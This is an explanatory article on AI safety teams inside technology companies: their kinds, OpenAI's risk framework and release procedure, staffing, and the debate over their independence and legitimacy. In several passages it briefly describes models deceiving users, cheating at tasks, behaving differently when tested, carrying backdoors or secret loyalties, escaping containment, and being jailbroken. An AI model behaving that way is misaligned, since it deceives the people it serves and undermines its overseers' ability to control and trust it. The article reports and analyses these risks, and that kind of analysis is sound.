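# AI Safety Teams Inside Technology Companies: Their Legitimacy, Remit, Independence and Limits

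## What corporate AI safety teams are and what they do

A corporate AI safety team is a group that an AI company employs to find, measure or reduce harm from the company's own systems. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI all have staff who do this work, though team names differ and change often.

Suppose a company trains a model that can help a novice through the laboratory steps of making a biological weapon. The company wants to sell access to the model, but most of the people such a weapon would kill are not its customers and never agreed to the risk. The first people to learn how much help the model gives are employees whose job is to report findings that may cost the company money. People disagree about whether a company should do this job at all, and about how far outsiders should rely on the result.

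In the late 2010s, after public criticism of algorithms that discriminated against marginalised groups, large technology companies published principles, built toolkits for measuring fairness and hired ethics teams with names such as "Responsible AI" or "Trust and Safety". Critics called much of this "ethics washing", meaning promises that improved a company's reputation without changing its products.

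Catastrophic risk is the possibility of mass death or comparable damage, for example through biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control of an AI system. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI were already studying loss of control in the late 2010s. In autumn 2023, in a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI announced a new team called Preparedness to measure and forecast catastrophic risks from its own models, in addition to its existing Safety Systems team. That December, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out the new team's duties: researching, evaluating, monitoring and forecasting risks, reporting regularly to a new advisory group, and running safety drills.

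### Kinds of team

Job titles vary, and one person may do several of these jobs, but the work comes in five kinds.

Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers and users mean, including in situations that nobody foresaw in training. Part of this work is writing down the intended behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The company acknowledged at the time that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Alignment researchers spend much of their week trying to bring models closer to the intended behaviour. They change the training data or the rewards, retrain the model, and look for cases in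 which it deceives its users, cheats at a task or performs differently when it can recognise a test.

Testers of dangerous capabilities try to find out how much damage someone could do with a model if it had no safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy on catastrophic risk, they test a variant of the model that almost never refuses requests, using the highest settings and the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would try to do the same. For biological weapons, they ask the model questions about five stages of making one, from the first idea to release, including how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. They also check whether the model can order precursor materials online. Outsiders often help with testing. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers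 (people who attack a system to find its faults) with backgrounds in 29 countries, according to the company's account in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI still treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound, since people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model.

A third group builds and runs safeguards, the measures that block or detect harmful use or behaviour of a model. Its staff train the model to refuse harmful requests, then test the refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round them. They also build automated monitors, read the cases these flag, close accounts, and decide which customers can use the riskier functions. OpenAI's investigators also look for influence operations among its users. Now that models act on their own as agents, staff also guard against the model itself by restricting what it can reach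 on a network and watching what it does there.

Responsible AI or ethics teams advise the people who build products. They look for problems in training data, apply fairness corrections to trained models, and judge whether a system is explainable enough for its intended use. Sanna Ali, a communication researcher at Stanford, interviewed 25 technology employees, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI, at companies with between 6,000 and hundreds of thousands of staff. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) reports her finding that ethics workers spent much of their effort on persuasion. They often had no power to require a review, so they had to win over product managers one by one, and they were often invited in close to launch, when there was support for only a few of the fixes. Some companies had a firmer procedure, in which the product team filled in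 an impact assessment early on and the ethics team joined the project from start to finish if the use was a sensitive one, such as bail or sentencing, and could treat some groups unfairly. The interviews are too few to show how common either pattern is, and Ali heard mostly from the ethics side.

The remaining kind is research on social and economic effects. It covers how the use of AI systems affects users' well-being, politics and jobs, and it resembles ordinary social science, with surveys, samples of conversations and published papers. OpenAI studies how persuasive its models are, how they affect emotional well-being and where they show bias. It handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, saying that the risk does not meet the criteria for inclusion. A bad result on persuasion therefore does not trigger the procedure used for a bad result on biological weapons.

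### Safety frameworks

That procedure comes from a safety framework, a company's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, lists features that recur across companies. They include conditions for halting development, an intention to test without understating the model's abilities, stated times for testing, some form of internal and external oversight, and a process for updating the policy.

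OpenAI tracks three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up AI research. To be tracked, a risk must involve severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, and new compared with what people could do with older tools, such as those of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow harm that can still be remedied is therefore excluded, however many people it affects. These criteria settle much of a safety team's remit, that is, which harms it must deal with and which decisions it may take part in.

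Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, this means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model at the Critical level opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a threat comparable to a novel pathogen of the most dangerous class.

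The company that writes such a policy can also rewrite it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was doing so in August 2026. Legislators have also begun to influence these documents. OpenAI now has a second one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's announcement listed harmful manipulation among the risks the framework covers, which is closely related to the persuasion risk that the company had left out of its other policy.

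### From training to release

OpenAI has published enough of its procedure for an outsider to follow a model through it, and GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, is a real example. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model should stay in a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to outside systems. Testing may start at this stage. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, staff choose a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) to assess.

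Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before deployment. OpenAI sets in advance the score on each test that would indicate the model has crossed a threshold. Staff compile the scores, and any information that affects their interpretation, into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI describes this group as an internal, cross-functional body of company leaders, so its members presumably include people from outside the safety teams.

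The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper study with expert attackers, laboratory work or outside assessors. It has no formula for making this decision. OpenAI first announced that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then ran more evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, that it had. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover flaws that nobody had yet reported and work out attacks on many well-defended systems, without a human guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had this designation. OpenAI had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document again before any model reached that level, and it was still rewriting the document two weeks before the Astra announcement.

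The safeguards a threshold requires, and when they must be in place, depend on the danger. For a model at the High level in biology, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and these must be in place before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, regardless of release plans. The timing matters because internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, often begins before release. A model that can break into computer systems could do so from inside the company during that period, and a check just before release would come too late.

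The next step is a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each route to harm, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group may then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. OpenAI says the group will try to make its further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is considerate towards colleagues, but it is a slightly worrying instruction to give a safety body.

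OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release a model to the public or to customers, and can approve or reject what the group recommends. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases. The people who test the model and build its safeguards therefore supply the evidence for both the group's recommendation and leadership's briefing, but the procedure gives them no vote on either.

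The public learns of this work mainly through the system card, a report published with a new model that describes how the company tested it and what it found. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of testing, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for deployment. For models beyond the High threshold, it also commits to publishing the safeguards. It may redact or summarise information for safety or to protect its intellectual property. Outside testers contribute findings, but OpenAI has the final say over what goes into the card, as it told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, in a 2025 survey. OpenAI's list of contents does not require it to record disagreement among its staff. David Robinson, who led the writing of these reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and made his own disagreement public. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi,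 quotes him as saying that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

### Size and spending

Nobody outside the companies knows how many people do this work. The best-known estimate comes from a March 2026 column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The companies declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to count safety staff using LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. Glass.ai identified 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined, a little over 3% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. It counted 119 of them at Anthropic.

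The count could be too low or too high. It misses people whose public profiles do not mention safety, and Anthropic objected that 119 "materially understates" the true number because safety work runs through all its key teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, though none of the three offered a better figure. But Glass.ai also included fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and these people are hardly full-time safety staff. The 3% figure is good enough to show that safety staff were a small minority in early 2026, but not to rank the companies.

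The March estimate is also becoming outdated. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in late November 2026 that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards and was moving more than 100 others. If the March estimate was close to right, those transfers alone would roughly double it, although some of those staff will work on computer security, which another count might exclude.

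Reliable headcounts for individual teams are rare and tend to become public when a team closes. OpenAI's mission alignment team, whose task was to promote the company's stated mission, had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

Computing power is the other scarce resource. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that the public should be able to see how AI developers divide their compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers about one week at one company, which decided for itself what to count as safety. It is also a share of research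 computing, not of the company's total spending.

Two OpenAI figures, both about 20%, are not comparable. In 2023 the company promised 20% of its computing power to a research team called Superalignment, which it dissolved within a year, so that figure shows only what OpenAI planned. Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring in 2026 at about 20%, which is the extra computing power used to watch models at work. There are no reliable public figures for the share of its budget that any of these companies spends on safety, or for how their safety staff are divided among the five kinds of work.

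### Legitimacy, effectiveness and independence

The debate over corporate AI safety teams mixes questions of legitimacy, effectiveness and independence, so even perfect figures would settle less than people on either side suppose. Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds or endangers other people, as distinct from the skill to make it well. Effectiveness is whether the work reduces harm. Independence is a safety team's ability to reach, report and act on a finding that the company's leaders would rather not hear.

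The case of Astra raises separate questions of effectiveness, independence and legitimacy. The questions of effectiveness are whether OpenAI's tests measured the model's hacking ability correctly and whether the safeguards will hold against a skilled attacker. A good security engineer with enough access could make progress on both. The question of independence is whether staff could have pressed a Critical finding against the wishes of the leadership. The published finding is weak evidence that they could, since outsiders see only the findings that leaders agree to publish. The question of legitimacy is who should decide how much extra risk of cyberattack a hospital or a power company has to live with, and no evaluation of the model can answer it.

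People often use evidence about one of these questions to answer another. The Glass.ai count measures effort. A larger staff might well do better work, but having ten times as many safety researchers would not give a company any more right to take risks on behalf of strangers. Ali's interviews are evidence about independence. Her subjects described problems they had no authority to make anyone fix, but she was not measuring whether the fixes would have worked. Anthropic plans to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like that of its internal risk staff. They could find out whether the company listens to its safety teams, but Anthropic would still make the release decision.

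## The case for safety teams inside AI companies

The fullest defences of in-house safety work come from people who do it or run companies that pay for it, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he tells listeners to check whether what he says makes sense rather than trust him.

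People can support in-house safety work without believing that the companies are safe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, took a job at Anthropic to help design Claude's character even though he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). He and Karnofsky both think that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do some of the work that would make AI less dangerous. There are four main arguments for this view, and a reader can accept some without accepting the others.

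### The maker's duty of care

Anyone who makes a dangerous product owes reasonable care to the people it may hurt. AI companies make such a product, and reasonable care includes finding out what it can do and reducing the danger. An AI company should therefore employ people to do that work.

The legal idea that makers owe such a duty is old. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a drinks manufacturer could owe a duty of care to a woman who said she had fallen ill after drinking its ginger beer. A friend had bought the bottle, so she had no contract with the seller or the manufacturer. Most people a misused AI model could hurt also have no contract with its developer. The parallel is imperfect because courts are more reluctant to hold a maker responsible for what a criminal does with its product.

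Few people would dispute the conclusion, but it establishes little. A company could also meet its duty by paying an outside laboratory, and if no amount of care makes a product safe enough, the maker shouldn't sell it. Carlsmith comes close to saying this about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He believes no developer has an adequate plan for building it safely, and no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. In his view, the only viable justification for trying is that someone else may build it anyway.

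That justification depends on what rivals would do, and a duty of care normally doesn't. A carmaker can't excuse bad brakes by pointing to worse cars. Karnofsky's answer is that leaving would achieve little. He told 80,000 Hours that many developers don't want to slow down and would welcome Anthropic's exit because it would improve their chances of winning. Even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, he expects that AI progress would slow only slightly. If he is right, that still doesn't show that the company is taking enough care.

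### Access to models and records

Safety researchers need the model itself, the data and rewards used to train it, and logs of what it has done. Before release, a company's own staff are usually the only people who have all of these. Company staff therefore have to do any work that requires them, unless the company gives outsiders the same access.

Karnofsky gives the example of Clio, which Anthropic uses to study trends in how customers use Claude while protecting their privacy. He also wants the company to track what its models do when its own staff use them, find cases of bad behaviour and work out the cause. This work can be useful even if no rival copies it, because the company can publish what it learns. Karnofsky expects new evidence, such as a finding about alignment or a real incident, to be the most likely source of any dramatic change in political will. That evidence may well appear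 first in a company's logs.

Speed is another reason to do safety research inside companies. Amodei argues in an essay that AI is advancing very quickly and is ahead of interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. A researcher who has to wait for a public release may be studying a system that its developer is already replacing. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, seems to have had similar reasons for working in industry. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do his research. Although he had lost confidence in OpenAI's priorities, he continued the work at another AI company, Anthropic.

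Companies decide who gets access, which weakens the access argument. Any outsider with the same models and logs could do much of an internal team's work, and Anthropic concedes as much in its plan for embedded evaluators. Outsiders do need time to learn the company's systems, and each additional person with access could steal a model or tamper with it. These drawbacks are reasons to choose outsiders carefully and limit their number, but not to exclude them altogether.

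Employees also give up some freedom to speak in exchange for access. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval for public writing about his work there. He may write freely on other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informed. He also expects informal pressure. An outsider may have less access but be freer to discuss what they see.

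### Fixes that developers have to make in training

Some dangerous behaviour by AI models comes from their training, and the best way to prevent it is to change the training. Only the developer can do that, so people who want to fix this behaviour have to work for the developer or very closely with it.

Karnofsky suggests that the company should look through the training for cases that accidentally rewarded the model for cheating, lying or seeking power, and remove them. Customers can't do this later because they never see the training episodes, and putting a filter around the finished model won't remove what it has learned. Karnofsky also worries about backdoors and secret loyalties, where someone tampers with a model so that it secretly serves someone else's interests. To prevent this, the company has to control who can access the model while it is being built.

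Carlsmith helps write the description of how Claude should behave, and that work also has to feed into training. He acknowledges that most of the risk of an AI takeover may come from models that disobey their instructions, and that better instructions would do little about those models. He still thinks the work is worth trying, partly because even an obedient model could do great damage if its instructions are flawed.

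The timing argument doesn't cover every useful safeguard. Developers can add filters and monitors around a trained model, and some of these are designed on the assumption that the model is already untrustworthy. Ideas for changing the training itself can also come from outside the company. A university group, for example, could develop a better method on a smaller model and hand it over to the developer.

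The argument also depends on how early the company brings in its safety staff. Many of the ethics workers Sanna Ali interviewed came in too late to change much. A team in that position gets almost none of the timing advantage of working inside the company.

### Setting an example for rivals and lawmakers

Companies resist safeguards that they expect to be costly or unworkable, and lawmakers hesitate to require them. If one company uses a safeguard in a competitive product, it shows that a company can afford the safeguard and still compete. Rivals then have a weaker excuse for doing without it, and lawmakers have a working example to copy. One careful company could therefore reduce the danger from other companies' models.

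This part of Anthropic's work excites Karnofsky most. He likes to take an idea that might reduce risk, discover "100 different ways in which it breaks", and fix them until the measure is cheap enough for others to adopt. People in the field call the cost of such measures the "safety tax". Karnofsky compares the process to solar power, which needed heavy research funding before it could compete with coal. He also hopes that a company with a good reputation for safety will attract better staff and force its rivals to compete on safety.

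He cites the campaign for cage-free eggs as a precedent. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food companies for pledges, and once a few had agreed, others followed quickly. He estimates adherence to the pledges at "like 50%, maybe more". He also says that AI risk can't be brought down to a really low level without government policy, so this approach is meant to improve the situation rather than fix it.

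Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest example of a method that spread. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, in which about 900 human judgements were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When asked to be respectful, the new models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Karnofsky says RLHF has "definitely spread throughout the AI ecosystem".

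He also admits that some people see this success as proof that RLHF was a commercial innovation all along, which is a version of the safetywashing charge. They have a point, because OpenAI's most striking result was about which answers people liked, and any company would want that improvement even if it didn't care about safety. Rivals are most likely to copy profitable measures, but those are also the measures they least need an example to adopt.

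Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a better test because they have obvious downsides. These filters check a model's inputs and outputs, and Anthropic trains them using written rules about what is allowed. In January 2025, Anthropic reported a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, in which the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. A rival can use these numbers to decide whether the protection justifies the added computing cost and refusals, though Anthropic ran the test itself. It is harder to show that other companies followed Anthropic's example. OpenAI also runs automated monitors, but filtering is an old idea that it could have adopted without Anthropic's influence.

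Amodei's favourite example is the safety framework. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, he said that Anthropic had been the first to release one and that the other companies all followed within a few months. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he added later in the conversation that Anthropic does not always lead, and that "sometimes they do something great and we follow them".

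The dates only partly support him. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, but Google DeepMind's came in May 2024 and Meta's in February 2025. The UK government also asked companies to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* points out that shared regulatory pressure could explain why rivals ended up with similar frameworks. The idea also came partly from outside the companies, since Karnofsky helped develop it in 2023 with people at METR, before he worked at Anthropic. Anthropic probably made the idea look more practical, but it is hard to credit the company with more than that.

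There is better evidence that company practice influences lawmakers. Karnofsky says the frameworks were always partly a prototype for regulation, and California now requires large developers to publish one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei has argued for starting with transparency legislation that binds every frontier company. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. If he is right, company practice will often be the only practice lawmakers can copy. The drawback is that they would be copying practices that companies were willing to adopt.

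Interviews from other industries suggest that a good example may be less persuasive than a bad one. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) asked 16 people at 13 companies what had made their employers spend more on responsible AI. All 16 mentioned fear of bad press, and one said that pointing to other companies' failures had worked best. Good press seemed to matter little, except at one company that wanted to live up to an ethics award. Most interviewees worked in fields such as finance, entertainment and healthcare, and their concern was mainly fairness, so this is only indirect evidence about frontier developers. The findings do fit another of Karnofsky's suggestions, to draw media attention to companies that refuse to adopt a cheap safeguard.

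Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, worried that the most reckless company may decide the outcome even if many others behave well. For example, someone who wants help with a biological weapon can look for the model with the weakest safeguards. Karnofsky agreed that this would be true if nobody copied the careful company. But if most leading companies did, he would expect the better-resourced side to win, much as the police usually keep criminals in check even though they must follow more rules.

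That comparison is more convincing for some dangers than for others. If most of the world's AI systems were well behaved, they might help to detect and stop a few that weren't. With biological weapons, one permissive model could be enough to enable an attack, so people might have very little protection even if nine companies out of ten were careful. Karnofsky acknowledged that biological weapons might be an exception, though a theoretical one so far.

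### A few people inside an unwilling company

All of this is easier to believe of a company whose leaders care about safety. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, of the non-profit Redwood Research, imagines a company whose leaders don't. It is in a great hurry, and it says it cares about AI risk but does little about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers never intended. Ten employees take that danger seriously. They have some freedom to build things but little political capital, and the company keeps them only as long as letting them work is less trouble than firing them.

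Shlegeris thinks a team of ten would be "much better than zero". It could still collect evidence of danger, add measures that make it harder for a model to escape, and do alignment research. Its measures would have to use few resources, and he sometimes imagines that the team has 3% of the company's computing power. They must also be very easy for everyone else to comply with, because colleagues will undo anything that makes their own work harder. He therefore favours techniques whose complicated parts stay within the team. People outside the company, who would greatly outnumber the team, could help by doing research that the company can adopt.

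Readers who replied to this thought experiment attacked its assumptions. One, drawing on experience at Google, objected that "approximately zero useful things" leave everyone else's work untouched. The same reader thought 3% of compute was far too generous and guessed 0.3%, because ten people would be 1% of roughly 1,000 researchers and the company would value their work less than other research. Others warned that the company might keep the ten away from the riskiest projects, stop hiring people like them, or prevent them from publishing evidence of danger.

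The critics are probably right about the compute. Even Anthropic, which advertises its concern for safety, put the share it devotes to safety at only about 6%, and an indifferent company is unlikely to give half that share to ten people it finds slightly annoying. But the reader who guessed 0.3% still thought the ten could do useful safety work, such as checking records of the company's internal AI use after the fact. That would slow down few colleagues and might catch something serious. The ten would have a much harder time changing how the company trains its models, since nearly everyone else's work depends on that. A small team with little support can therefore use its access, but it can't do much to influence training, even though it is there while training happens.

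### The drain on universities and public bodies

Each safety researcher a company hires is one fewer available to universities, non-profits and governments. Those bodies then have fewer people who can check companies' claims, and companies can more easily say that only they have the expertise.

According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2024, 70.7% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022 and 20.0% went into academia. In 2011 the shares were nearly equal, at 40.9% and 41.6%. These figures cover all of AI, so they don't show how many safety researchers went into industry, or how many would have stayed in a university if no company had a safety team. Safety staff are also somewhat concentrated in particular companies, with about a third of those in Glass.ai's rough count at Anthropic.

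Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that having so many safety-minded people at Anthropic could lead to groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave the field too exposed if Anthropic goes wrong. He replies, mostly on personal grounds, that the particular work he wants to do is better done there and that having many colleagues with the same concerns has some benefit. He says he is "biting the bullet" on the rest of the objection.

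Karnofsky defends clustering more generally, arguing that people often do better work among colleagues who share their aims and that a responsible company should get a hiring advantage from being responsible. He would be alarmed if more than half of the best safety people went to the worst companies, because that would reward the wrong behaviour. As a rule of thumb, he thinks eight or nine out of ten should go to the most responsible company they can think of, and one or two should try to improve a worse one. One commenter on Shlegeris's post favours spreading people out a little more, because they think an extra person at Anthropic adds much less than one at a company with hardly any safety staff.

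This advice is about how to divide people among companies, whereas the objection is about people who never reach a public body. Karnofsky does say that he doesn't want everyone to work at Anthropic, and that non-profits can offer a neutrality that companies can't. But he also says that when safety staff leave a company, it tends to replace them with people from capabilities work, which strengthens the objection. If he is right, a company may lose less than one would expect when a researcher turns down its offer, while a small public institute that loses the same researcher may have nobody to reassign.

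Whether AI companies are justified in drawing safety researchers away from other institutions depends on the job. Someone who wants to remove bad rewards from the training of a frontier model has to work at a developer or in close cooperation with one, so a university that loses that person could not have offered the same work. Someone who tests finished models could do much the same job at a government institute if companies gave it proper access, so that loss is harder to justify.

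## The case that in-house safety work mainly protects the company

Two groups of critics argue that safety teams do more for AI companies than for the public. Critics from AI ethics, who mostly worry about harms such as discrimination, say companies use these teams to hold off regulation while giving them too little power to change products. Critics who worry about human extinction say safety teams help dangerous development continue by making it look responsible.

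A company could answer the ethics critics by giving its team more staff and more say over products. The reasoning of the critics worried about extinction implies that this could make matters worse, because a better team is more reassuring to investors, recruits and lawmakers. These critics would be satisfied only if the team used its power to stop the development.

### Ethics washing

An ethics team can be useful to a company even if it never changes a product. The company can point to the team when a journalist asks about a biased algorithm, or tell lawmakers that it is already dealing with the problem. Critics call this ethics washing, by analogy with the older term greenwashing, which describes making a polluting product look environmentally friendly.

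In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied "ethics owners", their term for the people who do this work. They interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and headquarters or large offices in California. Fifteen had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs, and two were outspoken employees with no supervisory duties. Nearly all gave outside pressure as a main reason their roles existed. At ethics events in Silicon Valley, the researchers also routinely heard people describe ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government rules.

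Safety work can be useful even when a company does it for selfish reasons. In its annual report for 2018, Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned investors that AI products could raise ethical problems that would hurt its revenue. A company that believes this has a reason to fix its products as well as its image. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". But such a company has much less reason to act on a harm that is unlikely to cost it money.

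Metcalf and colleagues also found that ethics owners tended to work within three assumptions common in their industry: that talented engineers can judge ethical questions for themselves, that social problems have technical solutions, and that a company can do only what the market will tolerate. Checklists and software for measuring bias fit these assumptions, so engineers are willing to use them. The researchers feared that staff would complete a checklist and consider the ethical work finished, without asking whether the company should build the product at all. They compared this to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, before which engineers and managers followed their risk procedures but gradually accepted more danger.

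Seventeen interviews can't show how often this happens. The researchers also point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so outsiders hear about an ethics team's failures and miss some of its successes. This makes the teams look weaker than they are, although a company whose team had never stopped anything could give the same explanation.

### How much power ethics staff had

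If a company wants an ethics team mainly for show, it has little reason to give the team much authority, money or time. Two later interview studies found that many people doing this work were short of all three.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered for it on top of their official jobs. Most often, their organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press or the threat of regulation. Some staff used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had looked for bias in models about to go into use. Recommendations from a workshop on the early findings included letting people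 at every level of a company veto a project.

Sanna Ali's interviews with people who had to win over product managers one by one fit the same pattern. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) explain it as "decoupling", the term in organisational research for a gap between a company's official policy, its daily practice and the results. They trace the gap to several ordinary features of technology companies. Managers reward staff for launching products on time, and an ethics review may delay a launch. Companies also run on numerical targets, which are hard to set for ethics. When an ethics worker recommended software for checking how a model treats different groups, engineers asked him whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. An intern had to prove that harmful content would cost his company more than restraining it would,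 but he never saw strong enough evidence. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising.

Ethics workers took personal risks when they objected to a product. One man, who had started the ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected that if something went wrong near a launch, he would become a whistleblower with "really no protections in place for me". Many interviewees said that people from marginalised backgrounds were more likely to face this kind of pressure. They may also feel more obliged to speak up because they have experienced discrimination themselves.

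Ali and colleagues nevertheless think "ethics washing" is too simple a description. Some ethics workers did get products changed, by finding allies or by presenting a fairness problem as a flaw in the product's quality. Their success depended heavily on whom they happened to be dealing with, so such teams are an unreliable safeguard, but they are not purely for show.

All three studies depend on people who agreed to talk, and the resulting bias could be in either direction. Frustrated staff may be more willing to give interviews, but those with the worst stories may be legally unable to. Ali's group contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

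It is also unclear how far the findings apply to frontier AI companies today. None of the studies covered teams that test models for catastrophic risk, and comparable interviews with those teams are scarce. The available evidence is mixed. OpenAI now has written procedures that require tests before deployment, whereas most of Ali's interviewees had no formal review. But OpenAI's safety staff still have no vote on a release, and both Jan Leike and David Robinson left with complaints about how seriously the company took safety. Public resignations are weaker evidence than systematic interviews, because satisfied employees rarely make public statements about staying. The closest later study, by Wang and colleagues in 2024, supports Rakova's finding that bad press prompts companies to act, but it was also mostly about other industries.

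### Timnit Gebru and Google

Many of the people Ali interviewed cited Timnit Gebru as proof of the risk they were taking. Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. She and colleagues inside and outside the company had written a paper about the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These included the energy used to train the models and the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

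Gebru replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She wrote that if Google refused, she would agree a date to leave. Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It added that she had sent an internal group an email criticising the company's record on diversity, and that this email was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

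Gebru says Google fired her after she had only offered to discuss leaving later. Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

An academic conference accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021. This suggests the work was respectable, but it doesn't settle whether Dean's criticisms were fair. In February 2021, Google also dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules by moving files outside the company.

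The dispute over whether Gebru resigned is not central to the critics' case. Even on Google's account, managers decided whether the company's ethics researchers could publish criticism of a technology in which it was investing heavily. Many companies review research before publication and sometimes have good reasons to hold it back, but outsiders can't easily tell a justified objection from an attempt to avoid embarrassment. A single case can't show what usually happens to ethics staff who object, though this one may have made some of them more cautious.

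### Making dangerous development look responsible

Some people who expect advanced AI to cause human extinction think safety researchers shouldn't work at frontier companies at all. They have argued this mostly on online forums.

Critics doubt that safety research can keep up. In most industries, engineers make a machine safe by limiting what it is for, who will use it and where. AI companies want their models to do almost anything for almost anyone, and they keep making them larger and connecting them to more outside systems. The number of things that could go wrong may therefore grow faster than researchers can investigate them. Competition makes this worse, since managers can move safety staff onto commercial work, and people who spend long hours among well-paid colleagues may gradually stop questioning the project.

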